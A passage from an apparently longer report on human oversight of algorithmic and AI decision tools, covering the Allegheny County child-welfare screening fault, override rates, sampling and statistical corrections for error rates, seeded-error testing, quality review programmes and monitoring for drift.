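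People can also rely on a system too much and too little at once. A reviewer who rejects 45% of outputs, regardless of whether they are correct, misses 55% of the errors and rejects 45% of the correct outputs. Average reliance would not show this, so a study has to report results for correct and incorrect outputs separately.

A short online experiment can show what causes people to accept an error, because researchers know the right answer and assign people to groups at random. It is much less useful for estimating how often staff notice errors at work. Each of the Greek teachers saw a single mark, which was always wrong. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, a fifth of the advice was wrong. A caseworker whose tool is wrong 2% of the time may object less readily than people who see errors so often. But caseworkers may also object more readily because they know their field and answer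 for their decisions, while the teachers were rewarded for finishing the survey with a donation of 50 euro cents to charity.

Participants also know that a researcher will look at their answers, whereas staff may not expect anyone to look at their work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

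How much officials defer to a system can also change over time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more after using a system that usually works. They also cite an example of the opposite, from Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky courts. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Releases rose immediately, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

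## When staff override a system that is wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault showed child protection staff false risk scores. The county gave the data to researchers, who could not ethically have shown staff false scores on purpose to see how they would respond.

### The hotline and its faulty scores

When somebody reports concerns about a child to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to screen the referral in, which means opening an investigation. They can choose mainly in cases of suspected neglect, because the law requires an investigation of abuse and severe neglect. Screeners could already look up records on everyone in the household, such as earlier child welfare cases and mental health treatment. But staff found it hard to read and weigh so much material, according to *Developing Predictive Risk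 Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a set of documents from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS).

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, one statistical model estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years, and another estimated the chance of a further referral. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate.

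The fault affected the models' inputs. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file, so a parent with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. In a Q&A, Allegheny County DHS (2019) says some calculations searched tables that received the data only later in the process. That could produce false zeros, though DHS does not name it as the cause.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff can tell when a score is wrong. They recalculated each score with the correct inputs and compared it with the score the screener had seen. Some differences arose because records change as a case develops, not because of the fault. For example, the county may later name a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

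Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later revised the paper, keeping its main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The new version gives figures for 10,946 referrals received between August 2016 and December 2017. The screen had shown exactly the recalculated score in only 22% of them, a lower score in 53% and a higher one in 24%, although many of the differences were small. The label was wrong less often, but its errors had more serious effects. It was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it, while only 41 referrals carried it by mistake.

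De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the screen.

| What the screen showed | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other referrals | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all referrals | 66% |
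| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |

Referrals that should have carried the label had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the tool's removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the families for services when the correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators could not see the scores, so the scores did not directly influence their findings. Nobody investigated the referrals that staff screened out, so the comparison doesn't show how many children staff missed.

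### Correcting the score or reading the file

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. The 57% in the table suggests that staff resisted a mistaken label even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But if that figure is based on about 41 referrals, as the revised count implies, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance.

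In the revised paper, Fogliato and colleagues also compare referrals that had a mistaken label with similar referrals that had none. They estimate that the mistaken label made an investigation more likely, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's strict test of statistical significance, but they see a "tendency toward automation bias" when the label appeared. Both papers could be right, because staff may have resisted mistaken labels more often than correct ones and still have opened some investigations only because of the label.

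Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar imbalance in 14,475 referrals. Among referrals with the same displayed score and similar characteristics, screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low than if it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely if its score was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find it harder to recognise scores that are too high, and may worry more about missing a child at risk than about an unnecessary investigation.

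These figures don't prove that any screener recognised a score as wrong. The errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the details of the case. A query that returned zero left out the most information about families with long histories, who probably also gave screeners more reason for concern. A screener who read the file and never looked at the score would therefore also have screened in more of the referrals whose scores were too low.

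Screeners used the score but seem to have given it little weight. Cheng and Chouldechova found that each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. At that rate, a score that was five points too low would reduce the chance by only 5 or 6 percentage points. This limited both how much a wrong score could mislead staff and how much a correct one could help them.

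Introducing the tool still changed decisions. Before it existed, staff screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the label. Afterwards they screened in 71% of qualifying referrals, although most of those referrals didn't show the label. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

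The staff's own judgement also reduced the racial gap in screening rates. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the tool had made the decisions, with the same number of investigations, it would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals. Staff actually screened in 62% and 53%. They followed the scores about equally closely for both groups, so the smaller gap came from the other information they considered.

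### Evidence that the fault did not affect

The screeners had two sources of evidence that the faulty calculation did not affect. They had heard the caller's account, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. If the tool counted no earlier referrals for a family that had five, the screener could see all five in the file.

This kind of independence matters more than the number of sources. Suppose the county had replaced the file with a summary that used the same faulty queries. The summary would have shown a family with no history, which would have matched the low score. A screener who compared the two would have become more confident in a wrong score.

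Evidence can also be independent of one error but not of another. The case records exposed false zeros because the fault arose after staff had entered the information. If someone had recorded a referral under the wrong family, both the file and the score would have been wrong, and only the caller or another outside source could have revealed the mistake.

Independent evidence helps only if staff look at it. In a survey that DHS describes, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Some had already searched them, and others thought it unnecessary because the score was based on the same data, an assumption that the fault made unsafe.

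De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether the tool's lack of explanation helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the zeros. But staff might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and missed more errors.

Having learned the job before the tool existed, as many of the staff had, does not seem to explain their success, because newer screeners compensated for the fault just as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked both with and without the tool, with 16 who started after its introduction and 49 temporary or occasional screeners. When an unlabelled referral had a score that was too low, all three groups raised their screen-in rate by about 14 or 15 percentage points, although the newer screeners followed the scores slightly more closely in general.

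This result fits the view that access to the records mattered more than experience, but it can't confirm that view because every group had access. The newer screeners also worked alongside senior colleagues and under supervisors who may have taught them to read the file first.

### Two years without a diagnosis

Staff made up for many wrong scores, but Cheng and Chouldechova report that the screeners did not know about the fault. Fogliato and colleagues report that the county discovered it. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) says the county confirmed to reporters that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years. The repair came on 1 February 2019, two months after the county replaced the tool's first version with a second.

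Signs of a problem had appeared much earlier. In a February 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting technical staff. These complaints alone would not have identified the fault, because screeners also distrusted scores for other reasons. For instance, the tool could not account for a family's improvement with help from social services.

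Staff find it harder to recognise a new fault in a tool that often seems odd, because one more strange score is not evidence to them that something has broken. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an earlier study of the same hotline, in which screeners had little information about how the tool worked, made a game of trying to learn more, and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly.

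The corrections also left almost no record. The county documented and reviewed decisions to override the "mandatory" label, but in 1,958 of the 1,999 labelling errors, the label was missing when it should have appeared. A screener who investigated a family with a score of 12 was therefore not overriding anything, and a manager who read every override would not have seen the case.

DHS admits that its original quality checks were insufficient and that the tool should have detected unusual inputs automatically. It also describes a problem that front-line managers knew about but did not report, and says it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls by how serious they seemed before running the score. Some of the referrals they set aside were found, sometimes a week or two later, to have high scores.

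### How caseworkers explain scores away

Records of decisions can't show what staff thought when a score surprised them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. These teams were told to open the score only after discussing the referral and reaching an initial view.

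The teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and added, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed what share of children with each score later left their homes, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. These percentages could have helped the teams interpret a middling score, but they discussed only the scores.

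Very high and very low scores got more attention. Caseworkers accepted them if they matched the team's view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched. If a score didn't match, the team usually looked for a flaw in the tool. Caseworkers said it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to single factors such as a parent's drinking, or missed context such as help the family was already receiving. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them.

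Some of these objections were sound. The tool had no information about the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Other objections were guesses. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials.

A high score changed the team's decision only twice. In one case the score was 16 and the team was unsure how a child had got some cuts. In the other it was 20 and the report alleged sexual abuse. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions across all the referrals they tested.

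These teams were unlikely to defer to a wrong score. They held to their first judgement more firmly than the participants in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, many of whom abandoned a correct verdict when they saw the AI's wrong one. This may be because the caseworkers had already debated the case with colleagues. But their explanations for scores they disagreed with would have applied whether or not the tool was working. If the Douglas County tool had started to return false zeros, a team could have blamed the low score on missing context and reported nothing.

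The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. It also doesn't show whether the team or the score was right when they disagreed.

### What an override rate can show

Public bodies sometimes cite the share of recommendations that staff reject as evidence about human oversight. This share varies widely. With the first version of the Allegheny tool, staff screened out 39% of the referrals labelled mandatory, while the reported rejection rate for RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons is 3.2%.

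The override rates don't measure the same thing. An Allegheny supervisor was deciding whether to investigate, and the score was only one consideration, whereas a Catalan official confirms or changes the rating itself. Local rules also affect the rates. In the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged or forbade overrides, a low rate would reflect the managers' restrictions more than the advisers' judgement or the algorithm.

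Even when two offices define an override in the same way, the rate combines several unknown quantities. With the error rate *q*, the detection rate *s* and the false alarm rate *f* defined earlier, and assuming that staff override every output they judge to be wrong, it equals

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The table shows three hypothetical offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations and have the same override rate as the Catalan prisons.

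| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Total overrides | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 4 | 4 | 31 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 272 | 29 |
| Detection rate | 93% | 9% | 3% |

Office A has a good tool, and its staff find nearly all of the tool's errors. Office B has a poor tool, and its staff let most of the errors through. Staff in office C reject recommendations more or less at random. The override rate of 3.2% could therefore result from excellent checking, heavy deference or no useful judgement at all.

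An auditor who reopened only the overrides would soon find the problem in office C, where 31 of the 32 overrides were mistakes. Offices A and B would still look identical, because 28 of the 32 overrides in each were justified. To tell A and B apart, the auditor would also have to reopen cases in which staff accepted the recommendation.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In the revised Allegheny paper, the screen showed the mandatory label on 932 referrals. If staff rejected about a third of these labels, as the 2020 analysis found, they made more than 300 overrides. At most 41 of these could have corrected a label caused by the fault. In the rest, staff disagreed with a label the tool had calculated as intended.

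Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on the standard used to judge them. DHS says many of the children were older and the allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. It also cites hospital data showing that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. In 2019 it was considering stronger measures to make staff agree with the tool more often in very high-risk and very low-risk cases. But a child can be at high risk even if the call gives no good reason for a neglect investigation. DHS also asked whether other services would suit these children better.

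Changes in how closely staff follow a system may be more informative than how closely they follow it at any one time. Cheng and Chouldechova compare referrals involving Black and white children during the fault and after its repair. During the fault, each extra point in the displayed score went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, with no adjustment for the wrong scores. In the 11 months after the repair, the rise was 1.9 points. Staff may have agreed with the scores more because they now matched the files. However, the county had also introduced the second version of the tool and a new rule for low-risk referrals, so the repair may explain only part of the change.

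## How sampling shows whether the system and its reviewers work

To find out how many wrong recommendations staff accepted, an auditor has to reopen cases that nobody questioned. Many offices already check the quality of a few finished cases, which they call a dip sample. This can show how often the system is wrong and how many errors reviewers miss, but the results depend heavily on how the office chose the cases and how reliable the checkers are.

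### From a sample to an error rate

Suppose an office draws 400 of a year's outputs at random, so that each has the same chance of selection, and finds that 20 are wrong. Its best estimate of the error rate is 5%. A different 400 outputs would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the office should also report a range. If a share *q̂* of *n* sampled outputs is wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval is

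*q̂* ± 1.96 × √[*q̂*(1 − *q̂*)/*n*].

Here the margin is 2.1 percentage points, which gives a range of about 3% to 7%. If the office repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The total number of outputs hardly affects the margin unless the sample is a large share of them. US federal rules for food assistance, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, let any state with a monthly caseload of 60,000 or more review as few as 1,020 cases a year.

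A random sample of 1% of cases can represent the whole, but this can be hard to accept. In 2015 the US Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the SNAP food-aid programme, complained that auditors had not made clear how few cases they had reviewed, including 80 out of 8,936 in one sample. The auditors replied that they had selected the cases at random, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015). With only 80 cases, however, the margin of error can reach 11 percentage points in either direction.

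The formula doesn't work when a sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An office that finds no errors in 300 checks therefore can't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean 500 errors in 50,000 outputs. It would need 3,000 checks with no errors to lower that limit to 0.1%.

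### Small groups

An office may learn almost nothing about a small group of claimants from a sample that is large enough for the office as a whole. In US unemployment insurance, states recheck a random sample of the claims they have denied. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) gives the results for 146 people whom Georgia refused because their past earnings seemed too low. Overall, 35% of these denials were improper, but the figures for some groups are based on very few cases.

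| What Georgia did before the recheck | Cases checked | Improper denials | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recalculate earnings | 132 | 29.9% | 23% to 38% |
| Recalculated, without an alternative period | 11 | 83.6% | 54% to 96% |
| Recalculated, using an alternative period | 2 | 33.6% | 5% to 84% |
| Other | 1 | 0% | 0% to 79% |

The intervals are estimates that ignore the survey's weights. They use Edwin Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than the one above. The zero in the last row means only that one denial was correct.

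Comparing groups takes even more cases. In the example at the start of the report, a tool failed 4% of the time for a group making up a tenth of applicants and 2% of the time for everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an office would need a simple random sample of about 8,000 cases. If it drew equal numbers from each group, about 2,300 cases in total would be enough, but it would have to weight the results by each group's share of all applicants to calculate an overall failure rate.

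An average can also hide a group for which the system nearly always fails. In Yorke's test of GPT-4o on questions to British prime ministers, the model's labels matched those of the human coders about 70% of the time. But on the 60 questions about public lands, 440 of the 480 labels from the eight versions differed from the coders' labels. The failure was easy to see because the sample included 60 questions on most topics, however rarely they came up in Parliament.

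### Random checks, targeted checks and complaints

Random selection is a slow way to find errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an assessor has to check about 50 to find one. An office that wants to correct as many cases as possible will do better with a targeted sample, such as unusually long files or cases where the reviewer's first judgement differed from the output. But targeted samples have another form of the selective labels problem, because their error rate depends on how the cases were chosen and so can't serve as an estimate of the overall rate.

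Complaints and appeals can reveal errors that no assessor thought to look for. But they come only from people who noticed a problem and had the means to pursue it, so a fall in complaints could mean the system improved or people gave up. An office needs random checks to tell these apart.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that assessors are always right. In practice, the share of outputs that fail review, *p*, includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. Like the override rate, it equals *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*. Solving for the error rate gives

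*q* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If 22% of outputs fail review, and reviewers find 80% of errors but also reject 10% of correct outputs, the true error rate *q* is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 17%. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers would catch 137 of the 171 errors and wrongly reject 83 of the 829 correct outputs, for a total of 220 failures.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for tests in which one AI system marks another's work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers an AI judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With this judge, a system that was right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one right 90% of the time would score 84%. The raw scores would overstate the first system's accuracy, understate the second's,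 and shrink the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 24.

The correction makes the result less certain. If the 22% came from 400 outputs, its margin of error would be 4 points, but the margin for *q* would be 6, or 10 if reviewers found only 50% of errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², so the correction works badly when reviewers can barely tell right outputs from wrong ones.

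An office also has to estimate *s* and *f*. If it measured them on 40 known errors and 100 outputs known to be correct, the range for *q* would widen to 8% to 27%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from *f*, because most outputs are correct and a small change in *f* affects every correct output. Offices should therefore test reviewers on correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same in the test as in ordinary work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. They call the assumption that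 the rates carry over plausible but untested. An office would make a similar assumption if it measured its reviewers on short files and applied the result to long ones.

When a weak checker finds no failures, that is almost no evidence that the system works. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an automated checker that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The paper concludes that when such a checker finds no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human checks. If human checks confirmed that the checker caught 20% of faulty outputs, its finding no failures in 300 outputs would still be compatible with an error rate of 5%.

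### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct way to measure a team's detection rate, *s*, is to plant errors. If an office plants 40 among the outputs a team reviews and the team finds 28, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82%. This shows that the team misses many errors, but not whether it is better than a team that found 60%. To reduce the margin of error to ±5 points, the office would need to plant about 320 errors.

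In blind double review, a second reviewer checks the same outputs without knowing the first one's verdicts, and a third person settles disagreements. Hiding the first verdicts matters because people tend to stay close to a judgement they have seen, as the Greek teachers did with the marks. This method uses real errors and can also reveal false alarms. However, errors that both reviewers miss are not counted, so the office will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers find.

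The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so their 10 errors are probably about half of the total:

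*N* = (12 × 10)/6 = 20.

Together they found 16 errors, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If they had found one fewer error in common, the estimated total would have been 24 instead of 20.

Capture-recapture assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of total errors too low. For the two AI models in Song's experiment, the method would give an estimate of about 102 errors, when there were 150. An office should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, particularly for omissions.

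### False threats at the airport

Many airports routinely seed errors. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is sufficient for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory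 retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

Reliability rose with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has a reliability of *r*, making it *k* times as long raises this to

*kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Increasing the number of images from 100 to 200, for example, would raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Caseworkers handle far fewer cases than screeners handle bags. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a caseworker with 1,000 cases a year would see 29 seeded errors a year and need more than three years to reach 100. Most offices could therefore use seeded errors to assess a team or compare two screen designs, but not to rank individuals.

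The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items, and those who detected more of the false images also caught more of the real items. But screeners detected a larger share of the false images, so one who finds 90% of them will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. The false images may be easier to detect partly because some look artificial.

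Average scores on the false images rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilful, or they may have learned to recognise images they had seen before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to distinguish the better ones from the worse, and by the last half-year it took 189 images to do so with a reliability of 0.7. The airport also had no usable measure of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

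### Seeding errors in live cases

Unlike a false gun, which disappears from the screen, a false sentence in a case summary could end up in a decision. An office that seeds errors in live work has to hold each decision until the software has restored the correct summary and the reviewer has looked at it again. It must also keep the false version out of the claimant's file. Even if nothing goes wrong, the check delays the case, and an asylum seeker could reasonably object to having their claim used as a test.

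Copies of closed cases avoid most of these problems, as long as reviewers can't tell them from live ones. The office also has to plant errors that resemble those it is worried about. A changed date is easy to plant but is a poor test of whether reviewers notice omissions. To test that, the office could delete an important point from a correct summary.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because it makes errors more common and the research on rare errors suggests that people then object more readily. That may be a good reason to seed errors permanently, but an office that stops seeding can't assume the same detection rate afterwards. Buser and colleagues mention a risk in the other direction. If screeners get used to seeing threats only as false images, they may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no false image.

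### Public programmes that rework random cases

Records from random rechecks in US unemployment insurance go back to 1988. Each week, states draw a sample of payments, and investigators reconstruct the claims using information from claimants, employers and others. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets a sample of 360 payments a year for the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 for the rest. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments in the 2025 reporting year at 12.65% of spending and underpayments at 0.50%. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 3 points for a state with 480 checks and an error rate of 12.65%, compared with less than half a point for the whole country.

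The figure for underpayments is less reassuring than it looks because a sample of payments can't include people who received nothing. States have therefore also sampled denials since 2001, checking 150 cases a year for each of three types. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. These checks are also limited because investigators examine only the original reason for the denial. In more than half of the low-earnings denials sampled in the 2024 exercise, they did not interview the claimant.

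In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme, states recheck about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again. USDA combines the two sets of findings in a regression to estimate each state's error rate, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. This serves much the same purpose as the correction for imperfect reviewers, because the federal review shows how far the states' findings can be trusted. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%.

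A second review is less useful when the first reviewers have a reason to find no errors. The USDA Office of Inspector General found in a 2015 audit that consultants or review committees in all eight states it visited had looked for ways to mitigate errors instead of reporting them. States could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones. In 2012 the agency in charge had also raised the smallest error that counted from $25 to $50, which lowered the error rate without making any payment more accurate.

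The agency disputed parts of the audit and said that other factors could have reduced error rates. But the temptation may soon grow, because states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefits themselves, in most cases as early as October 2027.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals made it possible to test whether quality review improves decisions. The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits. Between 2003 and 2016, it picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could then correct the draft.

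Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. Cases were selected for review at random, so the two groups were alike on average and any later difference would have come from the review. They found no appreciable difference in how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often the courts sent decisions back. The comparison could not detect a benefit that reached all cases equally, such as judges taking more care because any draft might be reviewed. But it is strong evidence that the review itself did little to prevent the errors that courts objected to.

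The Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when its review team had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works. Veterans are more likely to appeal weak decisions, so this rate can't be applied to all decisions. A court may also send a decision back because the explanation is inadequate, even if the outcome is right.

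The Board's definition of an error helps to explain the gap. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the Board's more recent practice. Reviewers count only errors they consider "undebatable". They send feedback only if the team's chief and most of its members agree, and the judge can decline to act on it. This strict standard probably keeps *f* low, but it may also make *s* very low. If reviewers counted only one real error in five and raised no false alarms, a reported error rate of 6% would mean a true rate of 30%.

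The Board's sample of about 300 cases a month was large enough, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points each month and about 1.5 points over a year. Those margins account only for chance differences in which cases were drawn, so the Board could estimate its rate of undebatable errors precisely and still not know how often it was wrong overall. GAO also could not verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data.

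Ho and colleagues think the review failed largely by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress by appearing accurate. David Ames, who worked on both papers, had run the Board's review office. An office that wants its reviewers to find errors should not reward them, or itself, for reporting few errors.

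Software could extend quality review to every decision. The US Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). Checking every decision removes sampling error, but people would still need to recheck a random sample to learn what the tool misses.

### Watching for drift

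An error rate measured in January may be wrong by June, because a system's accuracy can change after deployment. This change, called drift, can result from a new model, new rules or a different mix of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone follows combined results over days or weeks. It places drift under systemic oversight.

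A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to tell drift from chance. The office checks the same number of random outputs each month, *n*, and plots the share that are wrong. If the usual error rate is *q*₀, it draws limits at

*q*₀ ± 3 × √[*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*n*].

With a usual error rate of 5% and 200 checks a month, the upper limit is 9.6%, so 20 or more errors would prompt an investigation. If the error rate stayed at 5%, this would happen by chance about once in 30 years. If the rate doubled to 10%, the office would have about an even chance of noticing each month. If it rose only to 7%, the office would take more than a year on average to notice. Larger samples, or a chart that adds up small deviations over several months, would detect the smaller rise sooner.

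More errors on the chart could also mean the assessors have become better at finding them. Regular seeded errors help rule this out. To check whether the software has changed, the office can keep a fixed set of finished cases with agreed answers and run them through the system at intervals. If the results on the fixed cases stay the same while the error rate in new cases rises, the new cases are a more likely cause than the software.

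Fixed cases also make it easier to compare versions. Suppose the old version gets 450 out of 500 cases right and the new one gets 435. If each version was tested on different cases, the gap could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same 500, the office can compare them using just the cases where the result changed. If the new version corrected 15 errors and introduced 30, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time. The office has to update the agreed answers when the rules change, and should not give the cases to the supplier, who could tune the system to them.

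Even an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. Yorke ran GPT-4o five times on the same 1,200 questions, with the same instructions and the lowest randomness setting. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and GPT-4o assigned 65 of the questions to more than one topic across the five runs. An office should store the output that the caseworker saw, because running the case again may not reproduce it. It should also measure this variation before attributing a small change in results to a new version.

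A system's accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its individual results change. Yorke's eight versions of the instructions and settings had almost the same accuracy, but 24.3% of questions got different labels from different versions. If the labels had been decisions about claimants, switching versions could have changed the result for many people with little effect on overall accuracy.

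Part of the variation may have come from the supplier changing the model. Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment and used a general name for the model instead of a dated version. A supplier can switch such a name to a newer model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the versions came from the instructions rather than from changes to the model. An office should use a dated version where it can, and run its fixed cases before staff start using a replacement. It should also measure its reviewers again, because they may check the new version differently.

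### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Some systems send staff only the outputs that seem least certain. Reviewers can't find errors in outputs they never see, so if a share *r* of errors reaches them and they catch a share *s* of those, the overall detection rate is *r* × *s*.

Yorke tested a rule that flags any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version. The table compares the default version with one that asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The last row is an estimate that assumes the human coders' labels are correct.

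| | Default version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Errors that would reach a reviewer | 65% | 2% |

If reviewers found 80% of the errors that reached them, they would find about 52% of all errors with the default version and about 1% with the step-by-step one. Yet both versions followed the same rule and were almost equally accurate.

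The difference may be due to how Yorke's procedure calculated the score. It took the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at one point in its text. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have reflected the model's confidence in that answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Still, a technical detail that few managers would see can determine whether reviewers have anything to check.

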